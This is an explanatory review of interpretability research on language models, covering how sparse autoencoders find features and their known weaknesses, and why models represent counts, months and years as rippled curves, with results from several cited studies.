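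A unit can also respond to unrelated things without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one on–off unit and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the unit marks only context A, three tokens remain possible in the other contexts, and the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the unit marks both A and B, two tokens remain possible in every context, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training would favour the mixed unit because it leads to better predictions.

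### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to describe a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the directions:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, the constants $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions, which all have length 1, to minimise the average of

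$$L = |x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

Like Olshausen and Field's objective, a sparse autoencoder's objective adds a penalty on activity to the reconstruction error. The autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer it reconstructs has units. For example, Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 features from a layer of 512 units.

The penalty also makes the activations of active features too small. If $x - b_d$ is exactly $a\,d_i$ and only feature $i$ is active, the loss is $(a - f_i)^2 + \lambda f_i$, which is lowest at $f_i = a - \lambda/2$. Several newer types of autoencoder avoid this. TopK autoencoders keep the $k$ most active features for each input and set the rest to zero, BatchTopK autoencoders share a fixed number of active features across many inputs, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature.

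*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) treats the search for such directions as equivalent to sparse coding. But in sparse coding the elements compete until they reach a stable description of the input, while an autoencoder's encoder calculates every feature in one step. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder, though it is the weaker method, partly because a stronger one might find features that the model could not access.

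In a theory of V1, sparseness is a hypothesis about the brain that researchers can test by recording from cells. With a sparse autoencoder, it is an assumption the analyst makes to describe a finished model, which learned to predict text, not to have sparse features. Training the autoencoder will produce a fairly sparse description whether or not the model computes with anything like it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

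### A feature for Arabic script

A study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the method popular. They trained their autoencoder on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer of attention and a single layer of ordinary units. One feature responded to Arabic script. Such script made up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens, but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. No single unit responded to Arabic script this selectively, and the most similar one responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

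The autoencoder might have found a pattern in the text that the model never used, so the researchers also removed the feature's contribution, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder was trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the output. A second language model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature (a correlation of 0.91). But Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because it was easy to test, so these results don't show how many of the other 4,095 are equally good.

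Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) review 138 studies and argue that researchers have often treated different kinds of success as the same: recovering the right directions, describing features accurately, finding features that the model computes with, and finding features that are useful for some task.

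### Features of untrained models

A convincing description is easy to obtain even from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with several altered versions:

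- **All weights random**, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
- **All weights random except the embeddings**, the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens at the model's input and output.
- **The original starting weights**, from before any training.
- **A control** that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

To score a feature, a language model first described it from passages that activated it. The language model then received passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The control scored close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing, but the three random versions often scored about as well as the trained model, especially for the larger models. Early replies in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion, accepted the results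 but attributed them partly to this scoring procedure.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random models. It was the entropy of a feature's activity across tokens, which is low if only a few different tokens activate the feature. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. For example, one feature of a random model responded to "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson", while a feature of the trained model responded to various words about economic development.

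A random network has features like these because it preserves structure in its input. If the input is a sparse sum $x = \sum_j z_j v_j$, multiplying it by any weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = \sum_j z_j\,(W v_j).$$

The coefficients stay the same and only the directions change. Ordinary units are not linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserved sparse structure and perhaps increased it. They did not establish which effect mattered in the language models.

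These features are byproducts of the text, much like the place-like units in untrained vision networks. The autoencoder describes them correctly, since a random model's activations do carry the identity of the token. But the model's predictions are useless, so a clear description of a feature doesn't show that training produced it or that the model does anything sensible with it. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the features of trained models are equally empty.

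### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data whose features they knew. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They also set each autoencoder to have the right number of features, with the right number active at a time, which researchers can't do for a real model because they don't know those numbers.

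When the features differed widely in frequency, as they seem to in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last of which arrange features in nested groups) recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. TopK recovered 43 per cent, about five times as many, but this difference did not show up in explained variance.

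The autoencoders mostly found the common features. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so missing the rare ones barely worsens the reconstruction. This can't be the whole explanation, because when all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features, while BatchTopK found just 3 and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Many sets of directions must reconstruct such data fairly well.

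TopK's success may also depend on knowing how many features are active. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial test in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4 to 23.4 per cent when $k$ rose from 20 to 50. Researchers have to guess $k$ when they study a real model.

### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used another kind of null model, an autoencoder with restricted learning. One version had random decoder directions that never changed. Another had random encoder weights and could learn only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of at least 0.8.

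The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single feature. In the editing test, the researchers replaced some of the feature values for one word with those for another. A successful edit might change the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its output for the language spoken there as French.

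| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also came close on automatic descriptions, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is a little too strong. They compare the trained autoencoder with whichever baseline does best on each test, and no single baseline does best on all of them. Across two language models, trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

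The baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can be $0.8r + 0.6t$, where $r$ is its random starting direction and $t$ is any direction at right angles to it. It can therefore learn to have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has an encoder that learns when each feature should be active, and the probing test uses only this activity.

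However, that explanation does not apply to the frozen encoder. Its features are random weighted sums with learned thresholds, yet the best of them still recognise concepts fairly well. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

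In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found further problems with the standard tests. Scores on two of them could fall as an autoencoder trained. For the probing test, Chanin estimated that two single scores must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the table is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three runs, which lowers the threshold. A version of the probing test with 113 data sets instead of five was the most reliable, but it still had limited ability to separate variants of the same design.

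### Does a second run find the same features?

If an autoencoder discovered the model's own features, training it again from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a TopK autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. For a smaller one trained on Pythia 160M, 42 per cent were shared, and about 35 per cent of the features found across nine runs appeared in only one run.

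Some of the features without a partner had good descriptions, so a single run can miss real patterns. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest match in the other run was unrelated.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Unlike Paulo and Belrose, they compared only decoder directions. They also tried other types:

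| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. More training made more features stable, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

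The individual unstable features changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane, so the data don't determine which 20 directions produced it. This is a version of the rotation problem and has the same remedy, which is to compare what the group of features represents as a whole.

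Stability also distinguished trained models from random ones, which description scores had often failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had good descriptions. But a stable feature isn't necessarily a true one, because all runs share the same assumptions and may produce the same error. TopK was the least stable type of autoencoder in the table, but it was the best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

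Matching directions can also be misleading because the decoder can have the right direction for a feature while the encoder fails to activate it when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this by training autoencoders on a small artificial model with known features. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9 per cent of the features that matched a true direction were never active when the true feature was present. In a poor one, the figure was up to 77 per cent.

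### What an intervention can show

The best defence of sparse autoencoders is that changing a feature often changes the model's output in the way its description predicts. A careful intervention changes only the feature. If $f_i'$ is the new value, the edited activation should be

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

Replacing $x$ with the decoder's output would also delete everything the autoencoder did not reconstruct, and that deletion alone could change the model's behaviour.

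Even a clean intervention can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a simple case illustrates. Suppose one unit is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones but has no influence on the output. A second unit controls the output but is always 0 in normal use. A researcher takes the direction halfway between the two units and replaces a true statement's value along it with a false statement's value. The activations change from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output changes too. The researcher might conclude that the model uses this direction to represent truth, but the output changed only because the edit activated the second unit.

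A well-trained sparse autoencoder should be less prone to this error, because a direction that includes the idle unit would reconstruct normal activations poorly. Random decoder directions are not constrained in this way, which may be one reason why frozen autoencoders do better at editing than one would expect. The opposite error can occur if a model has two pathways for the same job, because removing a feature from one of them may have no visible effect even though the model uses that feature.

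Interventions can therefore provide good evidence that a model uses a particular feature, as they did for Arabic script. The evidence is stronger if the researcher sets the feature to values that occur naturally, compares the effect to that of an equally large change in another direction, and traces the effect through the later layers.

### Does the decomposition have to be unique?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" instead of a complete list of what the model uses. This defence is reasonable because two training runs can divide the same activations differently and both produce features that help predict what the model will do.

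For concepts that researchers already know, simpler methods often work as well as autoencoder features or better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that adding autoencoder features to a set of ordinary classifiers did not consistently improve their performance. In a test of controlling which language a model writes in, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 42.3 for autoencoder features and 84.5 for a direction calculated directly from the activations, although the two methods used different layers. However, *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title states that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering a model.

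Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are most valuable when researchers don't yet know what to look for. An autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, whereas a classifier needs examples of a concept. It matters less for this purpose if many features are unstable or wrong, because researchers can test the interesting ones afterwards with ordinary classifiers and interventions.

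Training methods may also improve. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained an autoencoder built from them. The new autoencoder had fewer unstable features and explained almost as much variance as before.

Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem when the goal is to list every feature in a model, for example to verify that it will never lie. A run that finds no feature for deception may have missed it, as one of Paulo and Belrose's runs missed the court citations. A feature that the run does find can also fail to activate when it should. For example, a feature for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" if another feature already covers that word. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more useful for finding what a model might represent than for ruling anything out.

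## Why do language models represent counts and dates as curves?

Some features in a language model are easier to understand together. One feature might respond when a line of text is about 45 characters long and another when it is about 55. A sparse autoencoder lists them separately, but both represent the same quantity, the length of the line. In several models, researchers have found that the activations for such quantities lie along a smooth curve that bends back and forth. These bends may be a good way to keep many values distinct in few dimensions, but models might also inherit them from the statistics of text.

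### Counting characters

Many e-mails, court rulings and source files have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line will break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width and the length of the next word. It receives only a sequence of tokens, without an image of the page or the lengths of the words.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a chosen width, between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

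Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder and found ten features that depend on the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so two are usually active at once. The ranges get wider as the count increases. They compare these features to place cells, though real place cells are less orderly in large spaces. Such features often change from one training run to the next, so it is reassuring that dictionaries of different sizes contained features with very similar ranges.

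They then averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, which form a twisting curve. The ten features correspond to points along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features represent the positions between them. Individual activations are less precise than the averages, and classifiers that predicted the count from single tokens were typically off by five characters.

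A linear decoder also predicted the count very well ($R^2 = 0.985$). This result is consistent with the model representing the count along either a straight line or a curve, because a curve can advance steadily in one direction while it bends in others.

### Why the curve has ripples

A curve that bends through a few dimensions is a compromise between placing 150 counts on a straight line and giving each count its own direction. If neighbouring counts have to be 1 unit apart to be distinguishable, the ends of a straight line are 149 units apart, which is too far for a network that keeps its activations within a limited range. Giving each count its own direction would solve this but would take 150 dimensions.

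The ripples follow from the compromise, as a small example shows. Take 12 values arranged in a ring and suppose that each should have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with all the others. Achieving this exactly takes 11 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five leading components of the similarity matrix. These components are waves around the ring, just as they are for pixels in a photograph, and here they have 0, 1 and 2 cycles. At distance $d$, the similarity becomes

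$$s(d) = \tfrac{1}{12}\big[\,2 + 3.73\cos(30^\circ d) + 3\cos(60^\circ d)\,\big].$$

The table shows the result after rescaling it so that each value again has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| Distance | Intended similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 |

As two points on the curve get further apart, their similarity falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in Haiku's average activations, in their classifiers and in the features. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled the rest. These points also settled into a rippled curve, so the result doesn't depend on exactly how a good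 arrangement is measured.

The curve is optimal only for the pattern of similarities assumed at the start. Gurnee and colleagues chose a plausible pattern, in which close counts are similar and distant ones unrelated, but they didn't derive it from what line breaking requires. Their argument explains why a curve in few dimensions would ripple if training favoured that pattern, but it doesn't show that training favoured it.

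### Circles from word statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain similar curves without assuming that a model needs to keep values distinct. They begin with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple algorithm assigns to words according to which other words occur nearby. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate probabilities. The algorithm approximately keeps the leading components of the matrix

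$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and about 0.67 if they do so twice as often.

For the months, the entries depend mostly on the interval. January and February occur together about as often as November and December do. Suppose, for illustration, that the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every additional month of separation, up to six. The components are again waves, now around the year. After removing the constant wave, which is the same for every month, the embedding of month $m$ is

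$$\big(0.57\cos 30^\circ m,\;\; 0.57\sin 30^\circ m,\;\; 0.41\cos 60^\circ m,\;\; 0.41\sin 60^\circ m,\;\; \dots\big).$$

The first two numbers come from the slowest wave and place the months on a circle, with January opposite July. The next two come from a faster wave that goes around twice a year, so January and July coincide in those dimensions. Plotting the first three numbers produces a loop with ripples from the faster wave, rising and falling twice like the rim of a Pringle crisp.

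Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured these quantities in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Each wave with one or two cycles should have two equal eigenvalues, one for its sine and one for its cosine.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue in the example | Measured eigenvalues | Predicted angle between months | Measured angle (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
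| 1 | 1.98 | 2.17 and 1.59 | 30° | 31° |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 and 0.76 | 60° | 66° |

The halving was only an illustration, so the sizes of the eigenvalues matter less than the rough pairs and the angles. The average for each interval explained 87 per cent of the variation among the actual entries, so the symmetry is approximate but strong.

Karkada and colleagues found that the theory also describes sequences that don't close into a loop. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open, rippled curve in both Wikipedia word embeddings and the language model Gemma 2 2B. In the word embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has unusually many articles. These kinks are evidence that the curve isn't designed only to keep years distinct, since that wouldn't require it to bend there.

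A language model's representation of a word depends on context as well as word statistics. "May" is also a verb, which moves its word embedding away from those of the other months. In Gemma, most of this distortion disappears when the prompt makes clear that the word refers to a month.

### Months that never meet

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur together. They set the matrix entry for every pair of months to 0, as if the months were unrelated. They did not change the text, although their summary describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

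The information about the months' order came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which shows the reverse. In a smaller matrix containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months again appeared in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" had no such effect. According to the theory, the combined effect of seasonal words on the leading components grows with their number, while the months' co-occurrences with each other contribute only 144 entries however large the vocabulary is.

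The circle depends on compression. According to the theory, an embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the altered zeros, and would then lose the circle. With fewer dimensions, the embedding has to rely on patterns that many words share.

The test shows that the circle doesn't depend on a few particular word counts. Deleting the sentences would be a stricter test, because it would also remove many of the seasonal words that occur near the months. To find out whether a language model depends on the same statistics, researchers would have to train one on altered text.

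### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues also extended the theory to other symmetries. One example uses Bach's 371 chorales. Transposing music to another key shifts all its chords by the same interval, and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. If these changes don't affect how often two chords occur near each other, the theory predicts that the 24 major and minor chords will form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of how keys are related, in the leading components. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.40 when the researchers shuffled the chord names.

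The other example is the night sky. Earlier researchers had found that language models represent 188 stars and constellations roughly on a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the components of this representation should be spherical harmonics, which are like waves on a sphere. The slowest-varying harmonics form the sphere itself, and faster ones add ripples. Five of the seven models had components in this order.

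The evidence that this came from text is weaker. In four astronomy books, the embeddings matched the sky with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. But Storan and colleagues chose these four from 24 books because objects close together in the sky tended to occur together in them. A sample of Wikipedia about 130 times as large showed no such tendency. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like the four books could produce a sphere as clear as the one in the best-studied model. A model might also have learned the positions from catalogues of coordinates, which the theory doesn't cover.

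### One shape, two explanations

The efficiency argument and the data argument use almost the same mathematics. Both begin with a matrix whose entries depend only on the distance between two values, and keep its leading components. The matrix contains the similarities that would be useful to the model in the efficiency argument, and how often words occur together in the data argument. Either matrix produces slow waves first and faster ones afterwards, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right. In Haiku, pure waves explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the same number of principal components, as we would expect under either explanation.

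The explanations are partly compatible. The data could determine which values are similar, while the limited number of dimensions determines how much detail the model keeps. They differ on whether training favoured the curve because it helps with a task.

The data argument is easier to apply to months than to Haiku's character count. A month's name is a word, so it appears in the text near other words. No word means "42 characters since the last line break", so the model has to work out the count from the lengths of many tokens. In Haiku, several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, each contribute part of the curve. Karkada and colleagues treat the character count as an example of the same pattern, but their proofs concern word embeddings.

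One way to separate the explanations is to change the data or the task and see whether the curve changes. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) did this with small networks. One network had to compress a list showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia. Its representations of the months formed a circle, even though the task didn't involve the calendar. As the researchers gave the network more hidden units, the months moved towards separate, perpendicular directions and the circle faded. Roman numerals kept their order through more of this increase. So the circle came from correlations in the data, but only while the network had to compress the word list.

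In other networks, the task alone produced the structure. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction of one American city from another. Each pair of cities occurred only once, so no two cities appeared together more often than any others. The network still learned a map, and a decoder fitted to some of the cities located the rest accurately ($R^2 = 0.98$). The network normally answered correctly 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when only the map's directions were kept in the activations and 22 per cent when those directions were removed. A network trained on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, similarly learned circles from uncorrelated inputs.

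A similar experiment could settle the question for line breaks. Researchers could train two copies of a language model on the same prose, one with lines of fixed width and the other with random line breaks. Only the first copy would benefit from counting characters, so if only that copy developed the curve, the task would be the cause. To test the ripples, researchers could vary how precisely the model has to count.

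### Does Haiku use the curve?

Whatever the curve's origin, Gurnee and colleagues have good evidence that Haiku uses it. They removed the curve's leading components from the activations in one early layer and, as a baseline, removed the same number of random directions. Removing the curve's components made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, and hardly changed them elsewhere.

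They also substituted one count for another by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one, in three early layers. In their example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, needs ten more, so the model should start a new line. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether it did. This is stronger evidence than removal alone because the new values occur naturally.

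The model also appears to use the shape of the curve. Certain attention heads compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. Each head rotates the count curve so that a count aligns with a slightly larger width, which makes the match strongest shortly before the line is full. The same matrix works for every width, much as one rotation can update any position in path integration. If the model represented both quantities along a single direction, the heads could only multiply them, and the product would rise steadily with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line.

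One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary roughly separates words that fit from words that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to make the model miscount. In records of changes to source code, the string "@@" marks the start of a passage. Inserting it into the aluminium example drew some of the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 other strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

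The model can't place line breaks well without a count, so training probably favoured the count because it helps place them. If so, the count has a function by the definition used here. The ripples might still be a byproduct of compression. The substitutions don't rule this out, because they moved the model along its curve without changing the curve's shape. A more direct test would remove only the fastest waves and check whether the model confuses neighbouring counts.

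### A circle that doesn't do the sums

The shape of a representation doesn't necessarily show how a model uses it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months as a circle but uses ordinary addition to answer questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and then converts 14 to February, although it could have rotated August by half a turn around the circle.

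They showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they took the part of the activations that represents the answer to the question about August and inserted it into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. Moving the result of $6 + 8$ into a question about months made the model answer "February". Even when the model gave the wrong month for 20 months after October, the inserted activations often showed that it had correctly reached 30.

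The addition does use circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year. It depends mostly on 28 units in one layer, and switching them off reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent. The model uses the same units for weekdays and hours. A circle for the resulting month appears only several layers later.

So the model doesn't use the month circle to do the addition, though it may use it for something else, such as converting August to 8, or 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse that conversion, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

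### Other models and other counts

Open models also track their position in a line, but some do it much better than others. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Fit of linear decoder for the count ($R^2$) | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
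| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects this is because the models' training data contained different amounts of wrapped text. That would be consistent with either explanation of the curve, and the two model families also differ in other ways.

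The two Pythia models show again that a model doesn't necessarily make good use of information that can be decoded from it. A decoder reads the count about equally well from both, but the larger model places almost twice as many breaks correctly. T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether these models use their curves as Haiku does. The curves in the better models are simpler than Haiku's, with nearly all their variance in three dimensions, compared with six for Haiku.

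In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in other ordered quantities. They tested two Gemma models and one Qwen model. Like Gurnee and colleagues, they analysed the average activation for each value.

| Quantity | Components needed for 90% of variance | Decoder on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 | 53–57% correct |
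| Column of a table | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of code | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row of a table | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

A rippled curve needs several components, yet Bassi and Tomar regard brackets and columns as the clearest successes because a single component holds nearly all the variance. This happens when the averages lie almost on a straight line, or when one value stands apart from the rest. Brackets seem to be the second case. In the model whose similarities Bassi and Tomar show, depths 2 to 10 have nearly identical averages and only depth 0 is clearly different, so the model mainly separates text inside brackets from text outside them. Their decoders were at least 99 per cent accurate on the training text but much worse on new text.

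The table columns are a better example of an ordered representation. Their representation may have few ripples because there were only nine columns to distinguish, and a short range needs less bending. Gurnee and colleagues found ripples for rows and columns in Haiku when they used larger tables.

The pattern does not hold for the size of numbers. The averages for tens, hundreds, thousands and so on had no clear order along the main components. Many sparse autoencoder features responded to particular sizes, but none of the 20 that varied most rose or fell steadily with size. A linear decoder could still estimate size moderately well, but this does not require an orderly curve.

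Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three leading directions between tokens with different values. In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the indentation decoder's accuracy from 93 to 43 per cent, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. This confirms where the decodable information is, but they didn't check whether the model then indented code differently. Of the counting studies, only the one on Haiku tested the model's own behaviour.

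The same model can also represent order clearly for some words and weakly for others. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) found the clearest order among adjectives of size, which ran from the smallest to "enormous" and "gigantic". Each kind of order had its own set of directions, so the model doesn't seem to have a single scale for everything that can be ranked.
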